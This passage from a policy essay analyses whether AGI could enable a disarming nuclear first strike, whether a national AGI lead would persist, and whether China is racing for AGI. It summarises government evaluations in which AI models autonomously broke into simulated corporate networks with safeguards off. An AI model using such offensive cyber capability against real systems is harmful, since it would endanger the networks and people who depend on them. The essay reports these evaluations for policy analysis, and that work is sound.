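Fearon then looks for things that no AGI could do. Physics rules out faster-than-light travel, but randomness is more useful to a military planner. If a general chooses between several attack plans by flipping coins in a private room, an AGI cannot know the choice until the order goes out, because it lacks the detailed information needed to predict the coins. A submarine captain could pick a patrol area in the same way. Complexity sets another limit. He does not expect AGI to predict next week's lottery numbers, or whether the United States and China will be at war in 2028, because too many hidden interactions affect the result.

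Complexity is a particular problem for a disarming first strike because thousands of steps must go right on the only attempt. Nobody can rehearse the destruction of China's nuclear forces, whereas the people who run an air traffic system can watch it every day and fix what breaks. AGI could run excellent simulations of a strike, but they would depend on assumptions about where the forces are and how they would react, so a general would have no good way to check a forecast of 99 percent success.

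### Finding hidden weapons

An attacker has to find a country's nuclear weapons before it can destroy them. Nuclear powers put some of their weapons on submarines and trucks because moving targets are hard to locate, but several analysts fear that AI will make them easier to find. Rose Gottemoeller, a former American arms negotiator, has warned that sensors everywhere, combined with large-scale data analysis, are making these forces vulnerable.

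Edward Geist of RAND disputes this in his 2023 book *Deterrence Under Uncertainty*. *More Data Is Not the Answer* (Lin, 2025), a review of the book, sets out Geist's two reasons. The first is that some of the data will be wrong, because sensors fail and enemies plant false information. An analyst needs a theory of which data to ignore, and that theory has to come from outside the data. For example, a program trained to recognize last year's inflatable decoy missile launchers may be fooled by a new design.

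Geist's second reason comes from computational complexity, the study of how much work a problem requires as it grows. To combine data from many sensors, a computer has to find a picture of the battlefield that fits all of it. Suppose it must decide whether each sighting is a launcher or a decoy, where each decision affects the others and the answer is useless once the launchers have moved. With 20 sightings there are about a million combinations, and a computer that checks a billion a second needs a thousandth of a second. With 60 sightings it would need more than 36 years. Good programs avoid checking every combination, but Geist argues that in the hardest cases the work still grows faster than any computer can handle.

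Fearon reads Geist as showing that AGI certainly could not solve the problem well enough for a disarming strike. Lin is more careful, pointing out that the mathematical result concerns the worst possible battlefield and that most battlefields might be easier. A computer can also often find an approximate answer with far less work. Gwern, in *Complexity no Bar to AI*, objects more broadly to arguments of this kind because a small advantage in intelligence can bring a disproportionately large advantage in results.

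These are good objections to the idea that complexity keeps AI weak in general. They apply less to a first strike, because an approximate answer that located 95 percent of 400 warheads would miss 20. The defender also tries to make the problem as hard as possible. Lin notes that a country knows its own forces and can test its tricks against a simulated attack, while the attacker has to guess at them. When radar exposed bombers, air forces flew lower and dropped clouds of metal strips to confuse it. Geist thinks AI would be most useful for this kind of concealment and deception. In *Deterrence under Uncertainty*, he writes of "fog-of-war machines", an idea that Karadeniz (2025) praises.

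*What Even Superintelligent Computers Can't Do*, a 2025 RAND paper by Geist and Alvin Moon, offers a preliminary framework for identifying fundamental limits on AGI, including limits from computational complexity and the laws of physics. If no trace of a submarine reaches any sensor, for example, better analysis won't reveal where it is. But the existence of a limit does not show how close today's forces are to it. A noisy submarine that follows the same route every month could become vulnerable to detection long before anyone builds a superintelligence.

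### The arithmetic of a first strike

Destroying every warhead in a large arsenal is hard even if each attack is very likely to succeed. Suppose a country has 400 warheads, and an attacker can destroy each with probability 0.99. If the attacks succeed or fail independently, the chance that no warhead survives is 0.99⁴⁰⁰, or about 1.8 percent. On average, four survive. To have a 95 percent chance of destroying them all, the attacker needs a probability of about 0.99987 for each warhead, or about one failure in 7,800 attempts.

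The attacker would also have to know that its failure rate was this low. To be 95 percent confident of that, it would need more than 23,000 realistic trials in a row without a failure. This calculation quantifies Fearon's point about testing.

Other assumptions are kinder to the attacker:

| Illustrative case | Chance that no warhead gets through | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| 400 separate targets, each destroyed with probability 0.99 | 1.8% | 4 |
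| The same 400 warheads, ten to a vehicle, each vehicle destroyed with probability 0.99 | 67% | 4 |
| 400 separate targets, then defenses that stop 90% of surviving warheads | 67% | 0.4 |
| 400 separate targets, then defenses that stop 99% of surviving warheads | 96% | 0.04 |

Warheads are often carried together, and a submarine can hold dozens. If they are grouped so that the attacker needs only 40 successes, it is much more likely to destroy them all than if it had to destroy each one separately, although the average number of survivors is the same. But if it fails, at least ten warheads survive. A leader would have to accept about a one-in-three chance of losing several cities.

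The last two cases add missile defense. Fearon discusses the disarming strike and the perfect defense separately and finds each unlikely, but Aschenbrenner's attacker uses both, so neither has to be perfect. The combination is still very demanding, because the attacker's defenses would have to work against whatever the target state had built to get past them. Fearon mentions decoys, missiles that change course unpredictably, and warheads that do not arrive by missile. He regards the engineering obstacles to a perfect defense as even worse than those to a disarming strike.

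### One attack on many weapons

The best reply to Fearon is that nuclear weapons might not fail independently of one another. A missile crew normally waits for an order, so an attack on the command system could disable hundreds of weapons at once. Such an attack would be one form of what Jim Mitre calls a "wonder weapon".

Suppose the attack on the command system works with probability q. If it doesn't, the attacker falls back on the first strike in the table. The chance that no warhead gets through is then

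q + (1 − q) × 0.018

If q is 0.95, the result is about 95 percent. The attacker now has to be 95 percent reliable at one task instead of 99.987 percent reliable at each of 400.

Fearon answers that such an attack would probably be temporary. If the command system were down for six hours, the attacker would have six hours to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government, and destroying the weapons would require finding the submarines. Some forces can also act without new orders. British missile submarines carry a sealed letter from the prime minister telling the captain what to do if an attack has wiped out the government. Dependence between failures can also help the defender. If the attacker's information about every submarine comes from one source, and the defender has discovered that source, the attacker may have the wrong location for all of them.

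Recent tests make the cyber route look less far-fetched than it did when Fearon wrote. The British AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a test on a simulated company network with no deliberately planted way in and stronger security than the institute's earlier one. The two Astra models, both from OpenAI, broke in without human help in every run they completed, while an older OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The institute had reported the first success by any model against its small, weakly defended network only in April.

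The test conditions helped the models. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) notes that their safeguards were off, no security team was watching, and a setup error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. That model succeeded in all 12 attempts, but a model with a true success rate of only 78 percent would do the same about one time in 20. The result is therefore much weaker evidence than someone planning a nuclear first strike would want.

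The larger difference is that the AI Security Institute's simulated attacks, according to its earlier report, begin once the attacker already has a way into the network. Isolating nuclear command systems is supposed to prevent that access. These systems may also use old or specially built equipment that a model has never encountered, and an attacker that sets off an alarm may not get a second try. Results on real software and hardware are more mixed. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the model solved 39 percent of the hard challenges, compared with 17 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol, but neither solved any in the top category.

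Isolated systems can still be breached, however. Stuxnet reached Iranian centrifuges that were cut off from the internet. Engineers have to update isolated systems, and submarines have to receive some orders by radio. Fearon expects that strong encryption and printed code tables could protect those signals, but he does not present this as proven. Defenders can also use AI to find their own weaknesses first. This helps most if both countries have similar AI systems, and least in the case that worries Aschenbrenner, where only one country has such systems. For now, the tests are better evidence of the danger to ordinary military networks, such as those that manage supplies, than of the danger to nuclear forces.

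### What deterrence leaves open

A country that cannot safely invade its rival might still be able to coerce it. Fearon argues that the target can respond to threats by raising the risk of nuclear war when the stakes are high enough. But many disputes are less important than that. For example, the leader in AGI could shut down its rival's ports for a day whenever the rival does something it dislikes. No government would start a nuclear war over one day's trade, but after 20 such days the rival might change its policy.

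Fearon also accepts that the first country to use AGI well in battle might take territory that a nuclear rival does not consider vital. He compares this with Azerbaijan, whose early use of drones helped it conquer Nagorno-Karabakh. AGI could help China disable American forces at the start of an attack on Taiwan, which might settle the dispute most likely to bring the two countries to war without either disarming the other. But Fearon lists Taiwan among the disputes that could lead to nuclear war. He also guesses that better surveillance and targeting would usually favor the defender, because attackers have to expose themselves when they advance.

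A state could also use AGI for subversion, which would bypass a rival's nuclear weapons. Fearon considers it fanciful that AGI could make most of a population believe whatever its owner wanted. But he expects propaganda to become better at spreading distrust, making it harder for governments to get people to act together. Nuclear missiles are little use against such propaganda, or against a small group that uses AGI to make a biological weapon. Fearon thinks this spread of dangerous abilities to individuals and small groups is a bigger threat to national security than conquest by a rival.

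The last danger comes from the countermeasures. If AGI makes a country's second strike look weaker, Fearon expects the country to try to restore it. In the first example above, doubling the arsenal to 800 warheads would cut the attacker's chance of complete success from 1.8 percent to about 0.03 percent. The attacker might then build more weapons too. Karl Mueller's work on perception suggests that this could happen even if both sides' fears are inaccurate. Michael Horowitz (2026) argues that nuclear states are more likely to use AI in ways that risk escalation at machine speed when they are less confident in their second strike.

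Fearon doubts that a leader would deliberately start a nuclear war because the odds had improved. He worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A government that no longer trusted its submarines to survive might plan to fire its missiles as soon as its sensors reported an attack, and a false alarm could then start the war.

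## Would a lead last?

Disarming a nuclear rival would take time. A six-month lead in AGI would probably be too short, but a lead that grew every year might eventually be long enough.

A calculation with invented numbers illustrates how much the two cases differ. Suppose the leader starts six months ahead, and rivals copy and catch up, shrinking the gap by 30 percent each year. After five years, about one month of the lead remains. If the leader instead uses its advantage to pull away, and the gap grows by 30 percent each year, the lead reaches about 22 months over the same period.

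### What makes a lead grow

In *Decisive Economic Advantage* (February 2026), the RAND economist Tobias Sytsma studied what decides between these two outcomes. He defines a decisive economic advantage as a self-reinforcing lead in which the gap in productivity and income keeps widening and, barring a large outside shock, the follower has no feasible way to restore the balance in time to matter. Sytsma takes no position on whether such a lead would bring military or political dominance, so a country could have one and still be unable to disarm its rival.

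His model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which differ mainly in how good their AI is, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. These gaps close as knowledge spreads, imitators learn from the leader, the leader runs out of easy places to use AI, and competitors build their own data centers.

Sytsma finds three ways a lead could overcome these forces. The first is self-improving AI, the intelligence explosion that Aschenbrenner expects. The second is learning from deployment. A country that uses AI widely gains experience and data, improves its AI, and can then use it for more things. The third is reinvested profits. A richer economy buys more chips, runs more AI, learns more and becomes richer still. In this case, a hardware shortage slows the leader but also protects its lead, because the follower cannot afford to catch up.

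Leaving hardware aside, two equations describe the feedback. Let T be the gap in the quality of AI and D the gap in its use, both on a logarithmic scale, where 0.5 means the leader is about 65 percent ahead:

yearly change in T = λ₁ × T + β × D

yearly change in D = ρ × T + λ₂ × D

A gap in AI quality shrinks on its own if λ₁ is negative and grows if λ₁ is positive. λ₂ plays the same role for a gap in how widely AI is used. β measures how much AI improves as its use spreads, and ρ measures how much its use spreads as it improves. Even when λ₁ and λ₂ are both negative, the lead keeps growing if β × ρ is larger than λ₁ × λ₂.

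For example, if λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, their product is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01, which is less than 0.04, and the lead eventually shrinks by about 10 percent a year. If β and ρ are both 0.9, their product is 0.81, and T and D eventually double every year, even though each gap would close on its own.

When hardware is scarce and investment responds quickly, the condition changes to

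β × μ > λ₁ × (λ₃ + μ)

where μ is the effect of higher income on hardware investment and λ₃ is the rate at which a hardware gap closes by itself. With λ₁ at −0.1, λ₃ at −0.15 and μ at 0.05, the lead runs away if β is above 0.2.

### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran the model thousands of times, drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges. The halving and doubling times in this table describe each gap on its own, without the other feedback:

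| Quantity | Range in the model | What the range means |
|---|---|---|
| Effect of a quality gap on itself (λ₁) | −0.30 to 0.50 | From halving in 2.3 years to doubling in 1.4 |
| Effect of a deployment gap on itself (λ₂) | −0.36 to −0.09 | Halving in 1.9 to 7.7 years |
| Effect of a hardware gap on itself (λ₃) | −0.37 to −0.10 | Halving in 1.9 to 6.9 years |
| Learning from deployment (β) | 0 to 1 | None to very strong |
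| Wider use because AI is better (ρ) | 0 to 1 | None to very strong |
| Income reinvested in hardware (μ) | 0.003 to 0.1 | About 0.3 to 10 percent of GDP a year |

The economies converge in 20 to 24 percent of the runs, depending on the length of the head start and the speed of investment. In the rest they diverge, and in 39 to 62 percent of all runs the leader is at least 100 times richer than the follower within 20 years. A leader 100 times richer that spent a tenth of its income on hardware would spend ten times the follower's GDP on it every year.

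The remaining runs diverge so slowly that the leader is on average only about 30 percent richer after 20 years. RAND counts these runs as decisive because the gap is still widening, but a planner looking ten years ahead might not notice the difference between them and runs that converge.

These shares depend heavily on the parameter ranges, so they are not probabilities. Sytsma draws λ₁ evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about five of every eight runs, and a positive λ₁ always produces divergence in this model. More than half of the other runs converge. Self-improving AI is present in 96 percent of the runs that reach the 100-fold gap. Reinvested profits drive 80 of the remaining 82 runs, and learning from deployment without a hardware limit drives the other two.

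The upper limit for λ₁ is also partly a guess. Sytsma starts from estimates of how much automated research would speed up software progress, then assumes that half of this progress matters for the quality of AI and that a quarter of the speedup stays with the leader. If only a tenth stayed with the leader, the upper limit would be about 0.2, and λ₁ would be positive in about two runs out of five. He had no historical evidence for β or ρ.

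The length of the head start matters less than the feedback. About the same share of runs converge whether the head start is 3 months or 24, and a longer one mainly makes the divergent runs more extreme. This complicates the arguments both for and against racing. If the world is in the convergent regime, a lead gained by sprinting will disappear, but if it is in the divergent one, a short lead could be enough.

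Sytsma also assumes that AGI can replace human labor perfectly and that nobody loses control of it. The second assumption leaves out the main danger of a sprint. He also keeps the strength of each feedback constant. If a follower learned faster as it fell further behind, fewer runs would diverge, and those that did could settle at a large but finite gap.

In the model, the leader is never behind in quality, use or hardware, which does not match the actual rivalry well. In a later summary for RAND, Sytsma points out that China is good at deploying technology and building infrastructure on a large scale, and could gain an advantage that way without the best AI models. If he is right, the first country to reach AGI might not keep its lead.

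### How far behind is China?

By the best public measurements, China is several months behind the United States. In April 2026, the American government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine sets of tasks in cybersecurity, software, science, reasoning and mathematics. The model performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the tests DeepSeek chose, it had performed about as well as American models only two months old.

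Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a similar gap using its own index of capabilities. Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed by an average of 7 months, with a range of 4 to 14 months.

The gap looks almost closed in other reports because they measure it in test scores. Caixin Global (2026) cites a gap of 2.7 percent from Stanford's AI Index. Bloomberg Intelligence found that the gap fell from 9 percent in May to 6 percent in June, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). By October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put it at around 3 percent.

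A small difference in scores can hide a large difference in ability if the test is too easy. In CAISI's evaluation, DeepSeek V4 scored 97 percent on one mathematics test and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 100 percent. But on an unpublished test of translating software between programming languages, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78. Across all the tests, CAISI's ratings imply that GPT-5.5 would solve more than 90 percent of tasks that DeepSeek solved half the time.

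The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July again raised doubts about the American lead. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) reported that it had finished ahead of Anthropic's Opus 4.8 in a broad ranking of text models, and that the supposed lead of 6 to 12 months might have collapsed. A week later, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, while the best American models reached between 28 and 29. On 41 tasks involving flaws in browser software, Kimi K3 never gained full control of its target, which the best models did about 20 times.

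The gap in hacking ability may still be narrowing. The newsletter Import AI (2026) quotes the British AI Security Institute's estimate that two recent Chinese models performed like American ones released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The gap was somewhat longer on tests that simulate a whole attack.

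Estimates of the lag can differ by months even when they use the same index. Epoch AI finds that open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026. It also finds that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace a gain of 8 points would take almost seven months. A change of two or three months in the estimated lag is therefore weak evidence that either country is pulling ahead.

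How much a lead matters depends on the pace of progress. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that the length of tasks AI can complete with a 50% success rate doubles about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*). At that pace, a six-month lead means the leader's AI can complete tasks about three times as long as the follower's can. If the leader's AI can handle a job that takes a skilled person 27 hours, the follower's can handle one that takes about 8.5 hours.

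Falling prices help a follower match the leader's earlier performance. In September, Epoch AI's *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* estimated that the cost of using AI to reach a given test score falls about 13-fold a year. The estimate does not cover the cost of developing AI. At that rate, a country that waits six months could buy the same performance for a little over a quarter of the price. That might be a good reason for a factory owner to wait, but a general who needs the best available system gains little from a lower price on an older one.

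### Copying, theft and chips

Much of the dispute about the lead concerns distillation, in which developers train one model on the answers of a stronger one. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, draws on more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In one project, researchers in Shanghai selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translated them, and built 10,750 training examples to improve a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. They could reuse each answer after paying for it once.

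Distillation cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers who use it still need advanced chips. The Shanghai researchers themselves warned that relying on it too much could leave developers dependent on other people's breakthroughs. An American official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers disagreed, saying that better engineering, algorithms and data had also contributed.

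If Washington is right, American companies could lengthen their lead by guarding their models' answers. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) gives this some support. The Chinese company Z.AI missed its planned November release of its next flagship model, and one unnamed source partly blamed better American safeguards against distillation. But Z.AI released a smaller model that month, and says a new design lets it match models about three to four times its size.

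Washington is also trying to limit China's access to computing power. The Commerce Department had restricted shipments of advanced chips to China, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in other countries. Since November 19, 2026, companies have needed a license to send advanced chips to data centers that provide "significant" computing power to Chinese-owned firms, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries where officials fear chips will be diverted, with an exception for many American-owned buyers. The department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), says the rule is meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the existing restrictions.

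Sources told The Business Times that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all its overseas computing power. Suppose that each new Moonshot model is four months behind the frontier when it comes out, and falls further behind until the next one replaces it. The company would be seven months behind on average with a release every six months, and ten months behind with one every 12 months. The average American lead would grow by three months, even if every new Chinese model were as competitive at release as before.

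Controls on chips and distillation would lengthen the lead without making it self-reinforcing. In Sytsma's terms, they weaken the forces that close the gap, but a runaway lead also needs feedback that widens it. He simulated the opposite case, in which a follower uses restrictions to stop a leader. Once the leader was five times richer, a strong package of restrictions on its chips, supply chains and growth prevented the 100-fold gap in 93 percent of the runs without self-improving AI, but in only 12 percent of those with it. Acting earlier raised the second figure to about 25 percent. A follower that waits for proof of an intelligence explosion may therefore act too late.

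Theft is a faster way to catch up than distillation because a stolen copy of the weights is the whole model. CNAS wants the United States to be ready to steal the weights if China builds AGI first. But even a perfect theft closes only the gap in AI quality. In the equations above, the leader could pull ahead again if it still got 2.7 times as much work from its economy through wider use of AI. With weak feedback (β and ρ at 0.1), the leader's AI would be only about 9 percent better a year after the follower stole its best AI. With strong feedback (both at 0.9), it would be 2.3 times better, and the follower would have to steal again to catch up.

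Theft would also help the United States more than China. The United States has plenty of chips to run a stolen Chinese system, but China might not have enough to run many copies of a stolen American one. The chip controls therefore protect part of the American lead even if the laboratories' security fails.

### How to tell which regime the world is in

Several measurements together could settle the question, but no single one can. The table lists what a government might watch, what each regime would look like, and the situation in late 2026.

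| Observation | Sign of convergence | Sign of runaway divergence | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag on unpublished tests | Shrinks over several years | Grows without new restrictions | About seven or eight months, with no clear trend |
| Pace of improvement | Similar in both countries | The leader speeds up and the follower does not | Fast in both countries |
| Gap after a successful copy | Stays small | Opens again within a year or two | DeepSeek matched o1 in four months, but was eight months behind in April 2026 |
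| Learning from deployment | Wider use improves AI only slightly | The most widely used AI improves fastest | Little public evidence |
| Hardware | The follower builds capacity faster | AI profits pay for a growing lead | New chip controls obscure the trend |

China's lag since 2023 has neither disappeared nor grown steadily, so it does not clearly fit either regime. It could fit convergence if American companies gain new advantages, for instance from better chips, as fast as Chinese companies erase old ones. The lead would then last only as long as the United States kept renewing it.

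The past may also be a poor guide, because the strongest feedback in Sytsma's model comes from AI that improves itself, and that feedback could become much stronger. The early signs would probably appear inside a laboratory, since public tests compare released models. A company that kept its best system for its own research could be getting further ahead while the published gap stayed at eight months. Outside evaluators with access to unreleased models could notice this earlier, particularly if they tracked how much each generation sped up work on the next.

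The November chip rule will make the next measurements harder to interpret. If the Chinese lag grows from eight months to 11 during 2027 and then stops growing, the most likely cause is the loss of rented computing power. If it keeps growing after Chinese companies have adjusted to the rule, and American progress is also speeding up, the case for runaway divergence becomes much stronger. If it stays at eight months or shrinks despite the rule, Chinese developers probably depended less on foreign chips and answers from American models than Washington believed.

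## Is China racing for AGI?

Chinese models trail American ones by about seven or eight months, but the lag does not show whether the Chinese government is trying to reach AGI first. Scenario writers who assume a race can defend the assumption by saying that China is in fact racing. Testing that defense requires looking separately at what China's leaders say, what the state funds, what Chinese laboratories want to build, and what they can build with the chips they have. These four kinds of evidence do not all support the same conclusion.

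In his study for CNAS, Stokes argues that AGI is a rising priority for Beijing but not its guiding aim. He bases this view on four interpretations of China's approach, which he concludes is probably a "messy and still-developing mix" of all four. In *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, Qian suggests that anyone asking how seriously China takes AGI should first say what they mean by AGI and whom they mean by China.

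### What the leaders say

Johnson (2025) makes the fullest case from official documents that China is pursuing AGI. *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy*, which he wrote for the Jamestown Foundation, an American research organization, traces the goal to 2017, when the State Council, China's cabinet, included theories of "general artificial intelligence" in its national AI plan. In October 2018, Xi Jinping told the Politburo, the Communist Party's top leadership, that AI was a strategic lever in global technological competition, and urged scientists to explore its uncharted frontiers. At another Politburo meeting in April 2025, a few months after DeepSeek's breakthrough, he called on officials to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage" (Johnson's translation).

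Some of this evidence depends on translation. The Chinese phrase from April 2025 has no word for "decisive". A more literal translation is "take the early initiative and gain the advantage", which favors moving early but could equally describe a plan for electric cars. The Chinese term for AGI can also mean general-purpose AI, and Qian, in *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement*, thinks readers could safely take it that way in 2017. Johnson is inconsistent about the term. He quotes it from the 2017 plan, then writes that policy in 2017 and 2018 stopped short of using it. He also concedes that Xi did not use the term in his 2018 speech, but thinks the speech presupposed the ambition to build AGI.

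The translation argument became much weaker in March 2026, when the Chinese government pledged in its 15th Five-Year Plan to "explore pathways toward" AGI and listed this separately from developing general-purpose models. Chinese leaders also hear about AGI directly. Zheng Nanning, the professor who briefed the Politburo in April 2025, uses the term for a machine that senses its surroundings, both physical and social, acts on them and adjusts to what it finds.

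But exploring AGI is far from racing to build it, and Qian points out that AGI does not appear in the plan's executive summary. She calls Beijing "AGI-curious, not AGI-pilled", the latter being Silicon Valley slang for convinced that AGI is coming and will change everything. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace makes a similar distinction in Thompson (2026), *How China Thinks About AI*, a collection of expert interviews. He says China's leaders care about AI far more than any other technology, but see it as a way to improve many industries and do not measure each advance by how close it brings AGI. If he is right, American officials who hear Xi talk about winning in AI could mistakenly assume that he means building AGI first.

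### What the state pays for

Chinese officials fund research under the name of AGI. Johnson lists several projects, starting with the Beijing Institute for General Artificial Intelligence, which the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed in 2020 to build agents with core human mental abilities. In 2023 the city promised shared computing power, open training data and support for new routes to AGI. The Chinese Academy of Sciences opened a center for AGI software in 2024, and Shanghai started an AGI program in April 2025.

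Some of the other projects look more like attempts by provinces to attract business. For example, more than 300 teams entered a national AGI contest in Anhui, and some winners could get large provincial subsidies if they set up there. Johnson gives no total for spending on AGI, so his list shows wide official interest but not how much the government would sacrifice for AGI.

Johnson relies most on the State Council's "AI+" plan of August 2025, which has milestones for 2027, 2030 and 2035. He reads it as making applied AGI a benchmark of national modernization. However, the passages he quotes are about AI agents, models for scientific research and companies organized around AI, and China could do very well at all of these without AGI. Johnson answers that Beijing sees wide use of AI and breakthroughs as compatible. Wide use brings in money and political support, while breakthroughs free China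 from foreign technology. This is a plausible and fair criticism of people who assume that a government interested in industrial uses of AI must be uninterested in AGI, but it does not show that Beijing is in a hurry to reach AGI first.

Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution reads the same policies very differently. In April 2026 he told a House committee that Chinese policymakers' goal is AI that will improve a wide range of industries and services, rather than AGI. *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* (Chan, 2026) describes several other races that matter more to them than AGI, an argument Chan first made in Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*.

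One race is for efficiency. Chinese companies have fewer chips than their American competitors, so they try to get more out of each. They rely heavily on a design called mixture of experts, in which only part of the model processes any given piece of text. Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters but uses only about 104 billion at a time, or less than 4 percent, according to Zhou's (2026) Chinese-language essay *From Technological Change to Global Governance*. Companies also store the numbers in a model less precisely. Using 4 bits per number instead of 16 cuts the memory needed by three-quarters but reduces the model's quality somewhat.

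Another race is for users. Chan writes that people download Chinese models more often than American ones from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, and that Airbnb's customer service depends heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Zhou notes that Moonshot, DeepSeek and Z.AI all publish the weights of their leading models. This is good evidence against the view that China is sprinting for a decisive prize, since a government that expected its best model to give it power over everyone else would be unlikely to let its companies publish it. But China may allow this only because it is behind and can gain users by giving away what the leader already has. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* cites a Reuters report from July 2026 that Chinese regulators were considering limits on foreign access to the most advanced models.

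Chan also describes a race to put AI into machines. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and robotics is a key target of a new US$138 billion national venture capital fund. Finally, China is trying to make nearly everything in the chip supply chain itself, and the latest five-year plan calls for "extraordinary measures" to break through export controls. Chan calls this crash program "Manhattan Project-like", but its declared aim is chips rather than AGI.

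The robots complicate Chan's argument because money for them could also be money for AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development* (Hannas, Chang and Chou, 2025), a paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), reports that China's top state-funded AI institutes are exploring routes to AGI that give AI a body, on the view that a machine reaches human-level intelligence partly by acting in the physical world and learning from what happens. Qian thinks the state is probably more concerned with a low birth rate and a shrinking workforce. American Affairs likewise finds that the most influential Chinese view treats AI as a general-purpose technology, much like electricity. A grant for a robotics laboratory could satisfy both an official who wants more factory workers and a scientist who wants AGI, so the budget alone would not show which purpose the money was meant to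 serve.

### What the laboratories want

The evidence for a Chinese drive toward AGI is much stronger among the companies. Alibaba's chief executive, Wu Yongming, said in September 2025 that AGI was a certainty and that the ultimate goal was artificial superintelligence. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, made similar remarks to investors in private in May 2026, and Thompson reports that a leaked transcript shows him devoted to building AGI. Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute for International Economics told Thompson that Moonshot also names AGI as a goal, and that other companies discuss self-improving AI on their earnings calls. Chorzempa describes himself as an outlier in thinking that Chinese companies are more serious about AGI and self-improving AI than most people believe.

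Jacques Thibodeau collected more of these statements in *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist calls self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thibodeau has the impression that Chinese companies increasingly believe in AGI but not in superintelligence, though Wu is at least one exception. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026), a South China Morning Post article from June, had already described Chinese developers as trying to close the gap with Anthropic in self-improving AI.

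Qian thinks the Shanghai Innovation Institute and MiniMax were already attempting what Americans would call recursive self-improvement, although neither used the Chinese term for it. In September 2025, the state-backed institute described a system that recorded how AI agents used their tools and fed the records back into training. The system also found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. A company that wants cheaper software has good reason to automate programming even if it does not believe in AGI, and doing so may also speed up its AI research.

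This is serious evidence for race scenarios. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument that the race is mainly an American story applies much better to the Chinese government than to these companies. But the companies' ambitions differ from those in the scenarios in two ways.

First, many Chinese researchers expect a different kind of AGI, which would arrive more slowly. Zhang Bo, who pioneered embodied AI research in China in the 1980s, describes three stages: language models interact with people, then agents interact with a virtual world, and finally robots interact with the physical world. A robot needs minutes or hours to try what a program could try in a second, so progress that depends on robots would be far slower than progress in software alone. There is no consensus, however. Z.AI concentrates on coding agents, much as American companies do, and DeepSeek shows little interest in robots. CSET's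 *China's Advanced AI Research* warns that Chinese research may produce something that does not look like human intelligence at all. If so, the US government could miss it by watching for a more familiar kind of AGI.

Second, a laboratory can want AGI without trying to reach it first. Chorzempa says the Chinese laboratories see themselves as fast followers, which leave the Americans to solve the hard problems of alignment and security and expect to build on the results. This strategy would shorten an American lead, so it matters to anyone counting on one. But in most race scenarios China sprints because it fears coming second, whereas these companies seem to regard second place as a reasonable plan. None of the three scenario sets compared earlier includes a future in which Chinese companies reach AGI soon after American ones while their government is still focused mainly on factories, though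 the present evidence suggests they should.

### What they can do with their chips

A Chinese laboratory that tried to race to AGI would soon run short of computing power. Alibaba, one of the country's largest AI companies, plans to spend more than US$53 billion on AI over three years, or about US$18 billion a year. Chan compares this with the US$650 billion that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend in 2026 alone, an average of more than US$160 billion each. He told the committee that the United States would hold the decisive advantage if everything came down to computing power and a race to AGI.

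Chinese chipmakers are growing quickly from a weak position. They supplied about 41 percent of the AI chips sold in China in 2025. Nvidia had held at least 90 percent of that market before 2023. Huawei expected to make 750,000 of its newest AI chips in 2026, and Cambricon planned to deliver 500,000 of its own. These chips are much less powerful than Nvidia's best, so Huawei links hundreds of its own into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. Manufacturing is the main constraint. Without the most advanced Dutch lithography machines, Chinese factories have to print each layer in several passes on older equipment, which ruins more chips and raises the price of the rest. The factories hope to increase their output of advanced wafers fivefold within one or two years.

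Electricity is much less of a problem for China than chips are. China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, and over four years it has added as much capacity as the entire American grid has. Zhou writes that the industry now sees power, not chips, as the hard limit on expanding AI. That may be true for American companies, but Chinese companies are limited mostly by chips. If China had enough chips, it could probably get new data centers running sooner than the United States could.

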